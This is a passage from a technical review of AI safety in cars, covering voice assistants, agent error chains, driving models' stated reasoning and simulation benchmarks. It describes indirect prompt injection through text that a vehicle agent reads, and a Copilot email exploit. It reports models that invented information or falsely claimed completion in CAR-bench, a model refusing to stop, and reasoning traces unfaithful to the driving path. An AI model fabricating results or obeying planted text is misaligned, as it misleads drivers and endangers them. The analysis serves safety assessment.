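Even an agent that understands the request can operate the wrong part of the car. On the night of 25 February 2026, the driver of a Lynk & Co Z20 on a highway in China asked the car to turn off the reading light. The headlights went off as well. According to the owner's account in the Global Times, attempts to switch them back on failed, and the car hit a guardrail. Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving* reports that the company confirmed a voice command had turned off the headlights. The company apologised and sent out an update that lets drivers turn off the headlights only by hand while the car is moving.

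Lynk & Co's assistant may not have used a language model, but the case shows how a request about cabin comfort can become a driving hazard. InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed* reports that owners who tested other brands found possible signs of similar weaknesses.

Language models can also act as if a missing function exists. Some CAR-bench tasks withhold a tool or information that the assistant needs. Models often broke a policy or made up information to satisfy the user, which the CAR-bench project page describes as putting completion ahead of compliance. An assistant that falsely confirms that it has switched on the hazard lights could leave a driver less safe than one that admits it has not.

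### Errors passed between agents

Dividing the work among agents lets designers limit what each agent can do, but it also adds points where errors can occur. If a task takes ten steps and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole task will be right about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, note that a small mistake early in a sequence can lead to a serious action later.

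For example, a passenger who feels ill might say, "I need to get out of this car soon." The personal agent could take this to mean that the passenger is in a hurry and pass on the goal "minimise travel time". The driving-strategy agent would then propose a faster route with more lane changes. The rule-based check would find no collision or traffic violation, and the car would drive past several places where it could have stopped.

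In a modular driving pipeline, engineers can specify how accurate a pedestrian's position must be, but they have no comparable tolerance for a phrase such as "in a hurry". As in the Warsaw accident, a sensible intention can be lost when it is turned into a detailed decision. To find out where this happened, investigators would need a record of what each agent received and passed on. Eslami and Yu list missing or unclear records as a separate hazard.

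### Text taken as instructions

A language model receives both the driver's request and a restaurant's description as text, and may treat part of the description as an instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A conventional navigation program displays the description without acting on it. In a vehicle, the text could come from a web page, a message, an outside service or a sign that a camera has read.

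The consequences depend on which tools the agent can use. A chatbot may produce a misleading answer, but an agent could send out private data or operate a device. Qi and colleagues cite a vulnerability, since fixed, in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without any action by the user. A car's assistant may also read messages and hold personal information.

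Eslami and Yu estimated the severity of this and other threats to vehicle agents. They scored each threat from 1 to 4 on each of four criteria: its effect on safety, how hard it is to detect, how long it lasts and how far it distorts the user's goals. Totals of 4 to 7 count as low and 14 to 16 as critical. Most threats stayed in the lower bands when a person was driving and the agent had little independence. Scores rose as the agent gained independence and rose further when the car drove itself. Threats that distort memory, goals or reasoning reached the highest bands.

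These are expert ratings and do not measure how often an attack would succeed. Because the points are added together, a persistent nuisance can score as highly as a brief danger. The pattern is still plausible, because planted text can do more harm when the agent has more functions to misuse and fewer people are watching.

### What the existing standards cover

Delay fits well within ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction. A slow answer is a performance insufficiency, and a long question or a busy computer can be its triggering condition. Engineers can set a limit on response time and test against it. Misheard and ambiguous commands fit too, but people can phrase a request in endless ways, so the search for triggering conditions has no clear stopping point.

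The refusal to stop is harder to classify, because the model was not broken and may have been following its training to decline certain requests. Feakins and colleagues treat the refusal as a problem of value alignment, which ISO/PAS 8800 defines as behaviour that matches human values and what people expect the system to do. These can conflict, for instance when a passenger asks to get out in a dangerous place.

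ISO/PAS 8800 gives the subject only a few short sections. Feakins and colleagues identify five measures in it and compare each with current practice:

- **Adversarial testing:** developers can look for harmful behaviour in the general model, and carmakers can test it in the vehicle.
- **Ethical frameworks:** researchers have published methods for arguing that an AI system is ethically acceptable.
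- **Value specification:** a carmaker can write instructions into the model's prompt, but this remains unproven in safety-critical uses.
- **Reward modelling:** training on human preferences can change a model's behaviour, but it is expensive and usually in the hands of the original developer.
- **Robustness testing:** engineers can test how the model performs on a well-defined task.

Buying in a general-purpose model makes safety harder to assure because the carmaker has little control over the model's training. In a safety argument for voice-controlled steering, Feakins and colleagues considered slow computation and misaligned behaviour as causes of a delayed response. They could not complete the branch of the argument on slow computation because most of the models they tested took too long. The branch on misaligned behaviour also remained incomplete, as they found no established way to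 build a monitor that would catch a wrongful refusal.

ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for vehicle cybersecurity, covers attacks on networks, diagnostic ports and wireless connections. It can help engineers prevent attackers from forging messages to the car or altering its stored data. Eslami and Yu argue that the standard assumes components with predictable behaviour and has no method for analysing an agent whose goals or memory an attacker has manipulated. A genuine message from a verified sender can still contain text that misleads the agent.

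Their criticism may be slightly too strong. ISO/SAE 21434 requires engineers to analyse threats, and they can include misleading text among them. It is harder to estimate how likely the attack is to work and to show that a countermeasure stops it. Errors passed between agents without an attacker are covered even less clearly, because they may involve no security breach and no single component that performs badly.

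### Agents confined to advice

One response to these hazards is to let agents give advice but not act on it, which removes much of the danger. If a driver asks which exit to take and gets a poor answer, the usual result is a longer trip. Henel and colleagues' racing assistant applies the same idea to commands, since a person must confirm each one before the base station checks it. Eslami and Yu's low scores for simple agents in human-driven cars also support this approach.

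That argument is less convincing for the assistants that carmakers already sell, because these do more than advise. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) lists windows, lighting and charging among the things such assistants control. Lynk & Co's assistant did not control steering or braking, but it could leave the driver unable to see the road.

Advice also protects people only if someone can judge it. Eslami and Yu warn that users may stop questioning an assistant they trust, and may give hurried answers if it asks for confirmation too often. Ramesh sees two general approaches to the safety of systems based on language models: making the human fully responsible, or verifying the outputs while the system runs. The first is weak when the driver is distracted, a possibility that raised most of Becker and colleagues' lane-centering ratings. In a driverless car, the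 advice goes to other software, which may have no way to detect that the agent has misunderstood the passenger.

Listing every function the agent can call and rating the consequences of misusing each one is a better test than the label "advice". ISO 26262 already provides a method. Suppose engineers rate the loss of headlights on a dark highway as S3 for severity, E3 for exposure and C2 for controllability, a total of 8, which gives ASIL B. If the assistant can turn off the headlights, it can contribute to that hazard, so engineers would have to develop it to ASIL B or show that separate software will block the command. The second option is much more realistic for a language model. Lynk & Co's update provides such a block for one function, while the agent in VehicleMemBench's simulated car can call 111 functions.

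## Whether a driving model's stated reasoning counts as safety evidence

Some driving models write out a reason before they plan a path, such as "slow down because a pedestrian is stepping out from behind the van". This seems to give assessors back an inspection point that end-to-end training removed. If the model writes "pedestrian", a tester can record when it did so and how far away the pedestrian was. After a crash, investigators can read what the model wrote just beforehand. NVIDIA promotes Alpamayo 2 Super, a successor to Alpamayo-R1, as making decisions "in a way developers can inspect, validate and trust".

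A driving model's written reasoning, often called a trace, helps an assessor only to the extent that it is connected to the scene and the car's motion.

### True, matching and causal

A driving model's stated reason can describe the scene correctly, match the model's action, and have caused that action. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true.

Suppose the model mistakes a signpost for a pedestrian and writes that it is braking for a pedestrian. This stated reason causes the car to brake and matches what the car does, but it is false, and the car behind may not stop in time.

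A model's stated reason can be true and affect the car's path, yet not match what the car does. For example, the model might write that it will slow down and give way to a cyclist who is really there, but the sentence might only make the car steer wider at full speed. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) show a similar mismatch in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* When they added a cyclist to a camera image, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield but planned to steer without slowing.

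The hardest faulty explanation to detect is one that is true and matches the car's action but did not cause it. Suppose the model writes that it is slowing for a cyclist who is really there, but it would have slowed anyway because the car in front was braking. Without that car in front, the model might write the same sentence and not slow down. A recording of the first drive would not reveal the problem, so researchers have to change the text or the scene and run the model again.

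### Training Alpamayo to be consistent

NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 on 700,000 video segments paired with explanations that link a driving decision to what prompted it. Human labellers had to list possible causes from the first two seconds of video, before the decision, so that they would not cite something the driver had not yet seen. An AI model wrote most of the explanations.

Learning from explanations seems to improve the driving. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that its model left the road in 11% of 75 difficult simulated scenarios, compared with 17% for a version trained only on paths. However, this result does not establish that a particular explanation caused a particular manoeuvre.

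Imitation alone left many explanations at odds with the planned path, so NVIDIA added the consistency reward. Software converts the path into simple labels such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", extracts the intended manoeuvre from the text, and compares the two using fixed rules. Text that it cannot interpret earns nothing. NVIDIA tested the effect of each reward on a small version of the model:

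| Training | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Consistency (0–1) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With reasoning reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With reasoning and consistency rewards | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With reasoning, consistency and safety rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded its driving model only for good explanations, the explanations earned better grades but matched the driving less often. Adding a reward for consistency between the explanations and the driving fixed this, but did not make close encounters rarer. Close encounters fell sharply when NVIDIA also penalised unsafe paths, though about one output in six still failed the consistency check.

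Even a perfect consistency score would not show that the reasoning caused the path. Foutter and colleagues prove that if a model's path comes from its reasoning, the two must be consistent. But a model can pass every consistency check while computing the path some other way. Alpamayo could do this because its trajectory decoder also receives the images and, as *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes, the car's recent motion.

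### Plausible answers without a view of the road

A model's explanation can sound right even when the model has received no visual information. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* with DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions about driving scenes. They gave 12 models clean images, images degraded in 15 ways, such as by fog or camera failure, and completely black images.

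Given black images instead of clean ones, GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score on open-ended questions about what would happen next and what the car should do. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about what other road users were doing was 59.0% with clean images and 59.5% with black ones. Guessing among the three options would give about 33%, and people looking at clean images scored 93.3%. The questions contained clues, such as which camera had captured an object and where it appeared in the frame. A model could combine these with general knowledge, for instance that most traffic goes straight ahead.

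Some models did depend on the image. The larger Qwen2-VL model, for example, fell from 60.0% to 23.5% on the same multiple-choice questions. The models were also answering questions about single frames, not driving. DriveBench is therefore weak evidence about any particular car, but it is a good reason not to accept an explanation just because it sounds plausible. When the researchers mentioned the damage in the question, many models scored lower, partly because they more often replied that they could not tell. In a car, that would often be the right response, but the model would need to give it without being told about the damage.

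A model's stated reasoning can also be true but irrelevant to the driving decision. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a car approaching a green light. The light is why the car proceeds, a pedestrian waiting at the crossing could become a reason to stop, and a vehicle parked on the shoulder is irrelevant. Alpamayo-1.5 correctly answered 36.9% of 7,285 questions about such distinctions, below the 45.8% expected from guessing. A general-purpose model built on the same language backbone scored 70.6%. Answers that the scoring software could not read counted as wrong, so formatting may explain part of the gap. Across 13 models, a small sample, accuracy on the questions was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of the planned paths (r = −0.1).

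### Experiments that change the reasoning

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) provided early evidence on whether a driving model's written reasoning causes the path it plans. Removing the reasoning made little difference to planning scores, while removing data on the car's motion and route lowered them sharply. But the study compared models trained with and without reasoning, so it could not show whether a given model uses the reasoning it writes.

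Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the text inside four finished models. They kept the images the same, changed the model's own explanation and let it plan again. One edit reversed the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". Others deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler. Any change of wording might shift the path slightly, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

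Δ = d(edited text) − d(paraphrase)

Here d is the average distance between the new path and the original one. If a reversed decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, Δ is 0.6 metres. For scale, the last column below shows how far the path moved when the researchers blanked the cameras.

| Model | Text deleted | Filler | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
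| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.44 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| ORION | 0.18 m | 0.19 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.03 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.10 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more to whether normal text was present than to its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the meaning, but even reversing the decision in its text had only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. Deleting the text changed the path no more than paraphrasing it did. False text could therefore divert the car, but in most scenes the model seems able to plan much the same path without text.

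A driving model can be safer when its stated reasoning has little effect on the car's path. If the model writes "the road is clear" while a pedestrian is in view, it is safer for the path to be based on the image. But the more the model relies on the image to correct its text, the less an assessor can learn from the text about why the car moved.

Manalu and colleagues also compared the unedited text with the path. When AutoVLA wrote that it would go left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's path did so in only 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance. The measure may underrate Alpamayo-1.5, whose explanations often concern small nudges around obstacles. On a road that bends left, a car that nudges right can still end up to the left of where it started. AutoVLA's better result does not show that its reasoning caused its turns, because the driving instruction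 it receives could shape both the text and the path.

In another test, the researchers edited the images to remove the object that a model's explanation had given as the reason. The new explanations no longer mentioned the object, which is encouraging evidence that they depend on the camera images. But the new path did not always match the new explanation. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's explanation changed from "nudge right" to "nudge left" while its path stayed roughly the same.

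Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, ran similar experiments at Uber with cars in the CARLA simulator. The text written by the model ORION agreed with its driving in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scenario and the distance to the hazard. When the researchers took an explanation that ORION had written while braking and inserted it during a drive on an empty road, the distance the model planned to cover in three seconds fell by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words in random order reduced it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated over and over reduced it by 0.85 metres. ORION's reasoning matched its actions and the inserted text affected its plans, but the meaning of the text did not cause that effect.

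Alpamayo-1.5 showed nearly the opposite pattern. When a stopped car blocked the lane 10 to 20 metres ahead, the model's text and driving agreed in only 13% of cases, partly because it had already slowed to a crawl and was still writing that it should slow down. Yet the meaning of its text strongly affected its driving. On an empty road, inserted text about a car ahead made it travel 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it otherwise would have. Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of this effect as an upper limit because NVIDIA trained the model on real roads, and the unfamiliar simulated images probably weakened its vision.

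Both groups found that the meaning of the text had little effect on ORION, more on Alpamayo-R1 and the most on Alpamayo-1.5. Reinforcement learning may explain why the effect differed between the two Alpamayo models. Manalu and colleagues describe the training after imitation as the only difference between those models, but the Uber team also lists a stronger language backbone and more data. The text's influence also seems to vary from scene to scene. In a single scene that Chembu and colleagues examined, contradictory explanations left Alpamayo-1.5's path unchanged.

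### When another model is the judge

People can compare a few hundred explanations with paths by hand, but large tests and training need an automatic judge, often another AI model, whose errors affect the results. On DriveBench's perception questions, human participants chose the right answer 93.3% of the time, but the AI judge gave them 47.67 points out of 100. This is probably because the judge gave credit for written explanations and the participants had not written any.

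A high rate of agreement between a judge and people can be misleading. Suppose each labels 90% of explanations "consistent" at random. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An observed agreement of 87% would then give a kappa of only 0.05 / 0.18, or about 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement.

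Foutter and colleagues checked their judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, against four people on 100 traces. For each trace, the judges assessed five links, such as whether the description fits the scene and whether the path fits the justification. Gemini agreed with the majority of the people in 87% to 95% of cases, with kappas from 0.52 to 0.83. Kappa was lowest for whether the justification followed from the description, which the people also often disagreed about. Simpler judgements are easier to automate. When the Uber team used three language models to extract facts such as the stated action, the models' majority vote matched human labels with a kappa above 0.94.

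The Stanford-led team behind the Gemini judge then used Gemini's labels to train a smaller judge, Pinocchio, and used Pinocchio's judgments as a reward in training a driving model. On drives in Germany, 61.4% of the model's outputs were consistent on all five links, compared with 43.4% for a model trained only for accurate paths. But Gemini also graded this test, so a model that had learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes would also have scored well. In a harder test, the researchers added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model responded appropriately in both text and path in only 7.6% of them, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, a difference of about two scenes.

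NVIDIA reports that GPT-5's evaluations of the explanations used for training matched people's 92% of the time. That result does not validate the separate critic that graded the model's own explanations. This critic both supplied the reward and measured the improvement from 3.1 to 4.5, so an assessor should ask for a final score from a judge not used in training, and for that judge's kappa on cases where the text and path conflict.

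### The time reasoning takes

On NVIDIA's test computer, Alpamayo-R1 took 29 milliseconds to plan a path without reasoning and 99 with it. The model used the extra 70 milliseconds to generate 40 tokens (words or pieces of words). A car at 50 km/h travels about one metre in that time. At the same rate, a 200-token explanation would take 350 milliseconds, during which the car would travel 4.9 metres. *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) attributes 78.5% of a larger version's running time to generating text. Huang and colleagues found with Alpamayo-1.5 that delays can be far longer on a busy vehicle computer.

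One remedy is for the model to reason only when necessary. *Counterfactual VLA* (2025) describes a model that drafts a plan and, in difficult scenes, reasons about whether to revise it. This improved the accuracy of its paths by up to 17.6%. Reasoning selectively also reduces the average delay, but the longest delays still come in difficult scenes, where time may be shortest. If the model mistakes a dangerous scene for an easy one, investigators will have no such reasoning to examine.

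Reasoning of this kind does not guarantee closer attention to the image. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* reports that the reasoning changed which manoeuvres models chose but did not meaningfully change which parts of the image they attended to.

### What a trace can be used for

In incident analysis, a reasoning trace can suggest a cause for investigators to test. In one of the Uber team's experiments, Alpamayo-1.5 got stuck on an empty suburban road in all four trials, while its trace mentioned speed bumps and animals that were not there. When the researchers replaced the trace with an instruction to accelerate, the car completed the route every time. The original trace suggested why the car got stuck, but the evidence for that explanation came from replacing it. To run the same test after a crash, investigators would need the recorded sensor data, the exact version of the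 model and the random values it used to generate the path.

Engineers can also use traces to find hazards, by searching thousands of drives for text that mentions objects the other sensors did not detect or that conflicts with the car's path. If the traces repeatedly mentioned nonexistent pedestrians near one type of signpost, that signpost would be a good candidate for a triggering condition under ISO 21448. Finding no such text would be much weaker evidence of safety, because a model can write a sensible explanation and still drive badly.

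In a moving car, a monitor could treat a conflict between the model's text and its path as a warning. The monitor would raise some false alarms, for example in cases like Alpamayo-1.5's, where the model kept writing that it should slow down after it had already done so. It would also miss any case in which the model fails to detect a pedestrian and neither the text nor the path accounts for that person. The text and the path come from the same images and much of the same network, so they are not independent safeguards.

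A model's reasoning trace cannot support a claim that the car will behave safely in future. Suppose the model writes "pedestrian" at 24 metres or more in every test trial. The modular pipeline has a similar detection requirement, but its planner brakes because of the detection. The end-to-end model might brake for another reason, or write the word and not brake, so the safety claim would have to rest on tests of the braking itself.

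Developers could make the stated reasoning stronger evidence by having the model plan the path from the stated decision alone, with no direct access to the images. Foutter and colleagues define fully faithful reasoning this way. But a sentence such as "slow down for the cyclist" leaves out the cyclist's exact position and speed, which the car needs to brake by the right amount. Adding those numbers would bring back the kind of fixed interface that end-to-end training removed.

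## Scenario tests and simulation

Engineers cannot safely test a car's braking by having thousands of people step out from behind vans, so they do much of the testing in simulation. The value of a pass in a simulator depends on how well the scenes were chosen and how realistic the simulation is.

### From operating domain to verdict

Engineers start by describing the operational design domain, for instance city streets with limits up to 50 km/h, day and night, without snow. They then write scenarios at three levels of detail, for which *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* gives the usual names:

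| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional | A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van |
| Logical | Car at 20–50 km/h; pedestrian appears 8–40 m ahead, walking at 0.5–2.5 m/s; how common each value is |
| Concrete | Car at 47 km/h; pedestrian appears 19 m ahead, walking at 1.6 m/s |

The simulator runs the concrete scenario. Suppose the car takes 0.6 seconds to start braking and then slows at 7 m/s², as in the earlier pedestrian example. At 47 km/h it needs 20 metres to stop. If the pedestrian appears 19 metres ahead and stays in the car's path, the car hits them at about 14 km/h.

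Engineers also need a rule for judging the result. The simplest is "no collision", but it would pass a car that stops with a centimetre to spare and fail one that another driver hits from behind at a red light. Many tests therefore also measure the margin, and count only collisions that are the car's fault. One run is not enough if the model's output is partly random, so University of York researchers ran each scenario 50 times for their edge-case paper.

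In ISO 21448 terms, a failed test turns an unknown hazardous scenario into a known one. Engineers can rerun that scenario after each change to the model.

### Combinations and coverage

The number of concrete scenarios grows very quickly with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with ten values each give ten billion combinations. At 20 seconds per run, that is about 6,300 years of driving. A thousand simulators running in real time would need more than six years to cover this one functional scenario, and engineers would have to start again after retraining the model.

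A common way to reduce the number of runs is to cover every pair of values instead of every combination. Ten parameters with ten values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of values, which makes 4,500 in all. A single run covers 45 of them, so covering them all takes at least 100 runs. But 100 runs can cover at most a tenth of the 1,000 combinations of any three parameters, so they could easily miss a failure that requires a low sun, a white van and a child.

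End-to-end models increase the number of cases to test. A van's colour is irrelevant to a planner that receives a list of objects, but a model that works from camera images might respond to it, or to glare or a wet road. Each extra parameter with ten values multiplies the number of cases by ten.

Any coverage figure depends on which parameters engineers list. They could test every combination of those parameters and never include a person carrying a mattress. The York researchers offer no absolute measure of coverage for their method, because its purpose is to find hazards that nobody has listed. A grid of test values also leaves the values in between untested, and only a mathematical proof can cover a whole range at once.

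### Object lists and sensor data

Engineers can test a planner with explicit inputs by giving it a line of data such as "pedestrian, 19 metres ahead, moving left at 1.6 m/s". Gerstenecker and colleagues tested their planner in CARLA this way. An end-to-end model does not accept such input, so the simulator has to generate new camera images, and often lidar data, every time the car moves.

CARLA uses a game engine to render images of 3D models that artists made. NVIDIA's AlpaSim normally uses scenes reconstructed from recordings of real drives. These scenes look realistic close to the recorded route, but blur or develop gaps when the car strays from it. Generative world models, the newest approach, produce video a few frames at a time in response to what the car does.

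Unrealistic images can make a simulated test too hard or too easy. A model may fail because the simulated street looks unlike the streets in its training data, or pass because a simulated pedestrian stands out more clearly than a real one would.

### Good scores without cameras

Open-loop tests avoid the problem by using real recordings. For several years, many researchers relied on nuScenes, a dataset of about 1,000 scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore.

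*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) showed that such a score could mean little, because a planner with no camera or lidar did well on it. The planner received 21 numbers: the car's recent positions, its speed and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight. Its paths were on average 0.29 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a leading camera-based planner. Its collision rate was slightly higher (0.19% against 0.14%), a difference of two or three samples out of 4,819.

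Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, tested a planner without cameras and removed the recent positions, which came from a human's driving. Its error was still only 0.35 metres, compared with 0.46 for UniAD and 0.37 for VAD when motion data was added to their planners. One reason is that 73.9% of the dataset is driving straight ahead, where carrying on as before is usually right. When the researchers gave VAD blank images, its perception failed completely but its planned paths hardly changed. Measuring how often planned paths hit the road edge was a better test and revealed part of the problem. The planner without cameras did so in 2.93% of cases, compared with 1.59% for UniAD.

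More varied recordings would help, but no open-loop test includes the consequences of the model's own errors. Guan and colleagues point out that the score may also penalise a valid alternative, such as waiting behind a cyclist whom the recorded driver overtook.

The NAVSIM benchmark replaces distance from the human path with rules about safety and progress. Its original score is:

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

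NC is zero if the car causes a serious collision, and DAC is zero if it leaves the drivable area. TTC rewards keeping enough time before a possible collision, C rewards comfort and EP rewards progress. A plan that gets 0.8 for progress and full marks for everything else scores 11/12, or about 0.92.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published open-loop results with scores on Bench2Drive, the closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. Distance from the human path did not reliably predict the closed-loop ranking of seven models (rank correlation −0.36, where 1 means the same order; p = 0.43). NAVSIM's score had a correlation of 0.90 across eight models, which makes it useful for choosing which models to test further. But one cautious model fell from third on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive, and NAVSIM's collision component alone had a correlation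 of only 0.45, compared with 0.83 for its progress component. The models' collision scores were all close to perfect, and Bench2Drive rewards completing the route.

### Closed-loop results in 2026

In November, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several driving models on three closed-loop benchmarks that use reconstructed real scenes. Their paper, *Lao Siji*, is named after the model they adapted from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system.

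| Model | NAVSIM (open loop, 0–100) | AlpaSim (0–1) | AlpaSim scenes with a score of zero (of 433) | HUGSIM (0–1) | Odyssey (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | 217 | 0.322 | 24.4 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 245 | 0.461 | 36.2 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | 299 | 0.280 | 13.6 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | 63 | 0.457 | 55.2 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.907 | 35 | 0.460 | 49.4 |
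| openpilot | 82.0 | 0.377 | 247 | 0.182 | 11.2 |

In AlpaSim, a car scores zero if it causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 metres from its route. Otherwise, it gets full marks if it covers at least 80% of the distance the human driver did. DrivoR had the best open-loop score but failed half of the AlpaSim scenes. Comparing it with Lao Siji and py123d_garage is unfair, because those two had trained in AlpaSim and the other models had not. Gao and colleagues accept that the low scores reflect the unfamiliar images as well as the driving. On HUGSIM, where none of the models had trained, Lao Siji, py123d_garage and WA-JEPA scored almost the same.

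The other road users in the AlpaSim test replay their recorded movements and do not react to the test car. If the test car stops correctly but sets off later than the human driver did, the recorded car behind can drive into it, so a model could lose marks for sensible driving. The scoring also leaves out traffic lights, so a model could run a red light without losing marks.

A closed-loop score also depends on everything between the model and the wheels. A conventional rule limits Lao Siji's speed to keep it from running into the vehicle ahead. When the researchers removed this limit, the number of scenes with at-fault front collisions rose from 15 to 76, and the model did no better than py123d_garage. An assessor who credited the neural network with the full score would miss how much the rule contributed to safety.

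Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found a more troubling case in Bench2Drive. The benchmark's standard controller turns a model's planned path into steering, but it sometimes steers towards the next point on the route instead. In some scenarios it overrode the model in more than half of all frames. On a ten-route subset, the researchers compared two models with a dummy that ignored its sensors, drove at a constant 5 metres per second and steered for the route points:

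| Driver | Standard controller | Without steering override |
|---|---|---|
| Constant-speed dummy | 48.57 | Not applicable |
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 |

Ten routes is a small sample, but the drop for UniAD is large. The benchmark's comfort score had a different fault, which was that across eight models it correlated almost perfectly (0.97) with the time the car spent standing still.

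Even a sound driving score is a poor measure of safety. In Bench2Drive, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7, so a car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route can still score 50. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a stricter measure, the success rate, which counts only routes completed in time and without a violation. The best model in Wang and colleagues' comparison had a driving score of 89 and a success rate of 70%. Newer benchmarks also test unfamiliar hazards. Fail2Drive, which *BLUE* (2026) uses, has 100 standard routes and 100 with rare, difficult situations.

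### Generated worlds

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a world model that NVIDIA built by further training Cosmos, its general video model, on about 21,000 hours of driving in 15 countries. The world model starts from one real image, a text description of the weather and light, and a simple map with lane lines and boxes for road users. The driving model chooses an action, AlpaSim moves the car and the boxes, and OmniDreams generates the next frames.

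OmniDreams initially produced inconsistent video when the researchers pasted an unusual object, such as an animal, into the first image, because the object had no matching box on the map. They therefore trained a version with some boxes missing, so that it learned to keep such objects moving plausibly. In the closed-loop comparison, OmniDreams generated video in batches, and the driving model could change its plan only every 533 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 7.4 metres in that time, so the set-up is unsuitable for testing the fastest reactions. The realism of the video also declined over a 20-second run.

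In *The Waymo World Model*, Waymo (2026) presents a simulator based on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model. Waymo adapted it to generate lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's route, the layout of the road and its users, or, with a text prompt, the whole scene. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac. The announcement gives no figures for how closely the output matches real sensor data.

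A generated simulation can have the same blind spots as the driving software it tests. Waymo uses one foundation model as the basis for its driving software, its simulator and the Critic that evaluates the driving. Suppose Waymo's recordings contained almost nobody carrying a mattress. The driving software might not recognise such a person, the simulator might never generate one or might draw an ordinary pedestrian instead, and the Critic might not flag a problem. The software would then pass the test because the same gap in the data had affected all three systems, which would be a common-cause failure in the testing process.

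Genie 3 should reduce this risk, because it learned from a much wider range of video than Waymo's cars recorded. TTNews quotes a Waymo spokeswoman as saying that this lets the company explore situations its fleet never observed. The argument is weaker for the lidar data, because Genie 3 learned from ordinary video. If no Waymo car has ever scanned an elephant, Waymo has no scan of its own to compare with the generated one.

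### Edge cases written by language models

World models supply the images, but a person or program still has to choose the scenarios. In the York paper, from October 2026, two language models running on a laptop do this. The first writes a scenario as structured text, based on the system's requirements and a description of its surroundings. The second criticises the scenario, and the first revises it. A simulator then runs the revised scenario. If the system often fails, the first model writes variations on that scenario. Otherwise, it writes a new one.

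The system under test was a simulated robot, not a car. It had to visit numbered tiles around a circular arena without hitting obstacles. The researchers compared 512 scenarios from the language models with 512 from each of two random generators. The robot completed about four-fifths of its runs on the random layouts. It completed fewer on the language models' layouts and had more collisions there. It repeatedly had trouble with dense clusters of obstacles near the starting point, which engineers can record as a triggering condition.

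The language models covered less of the arena than random placement did. They tended to use the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit. Some of the extra failures may therefore come from crowding rather than better-designed layouts. The researchers recommend using random generation for breadth and language models for difficult cases.

### Checking a simulator against the road

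The most direct check of a simulator's realism is a paired test. Engineers drive a real car through a scene, rebuild the scene in the simulator, run the same software there and compare the two drives. Raquel Urtasun, chief executive of the self-driving company Waabi, told Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026) that its simulator had scored 99.7% for realism in such tests. A high average can still hide important differences. If the remaining 0.3% were a share of driving time, it would be about 11 seconds per hour, which could include the moment a pedestrian steps into the road.

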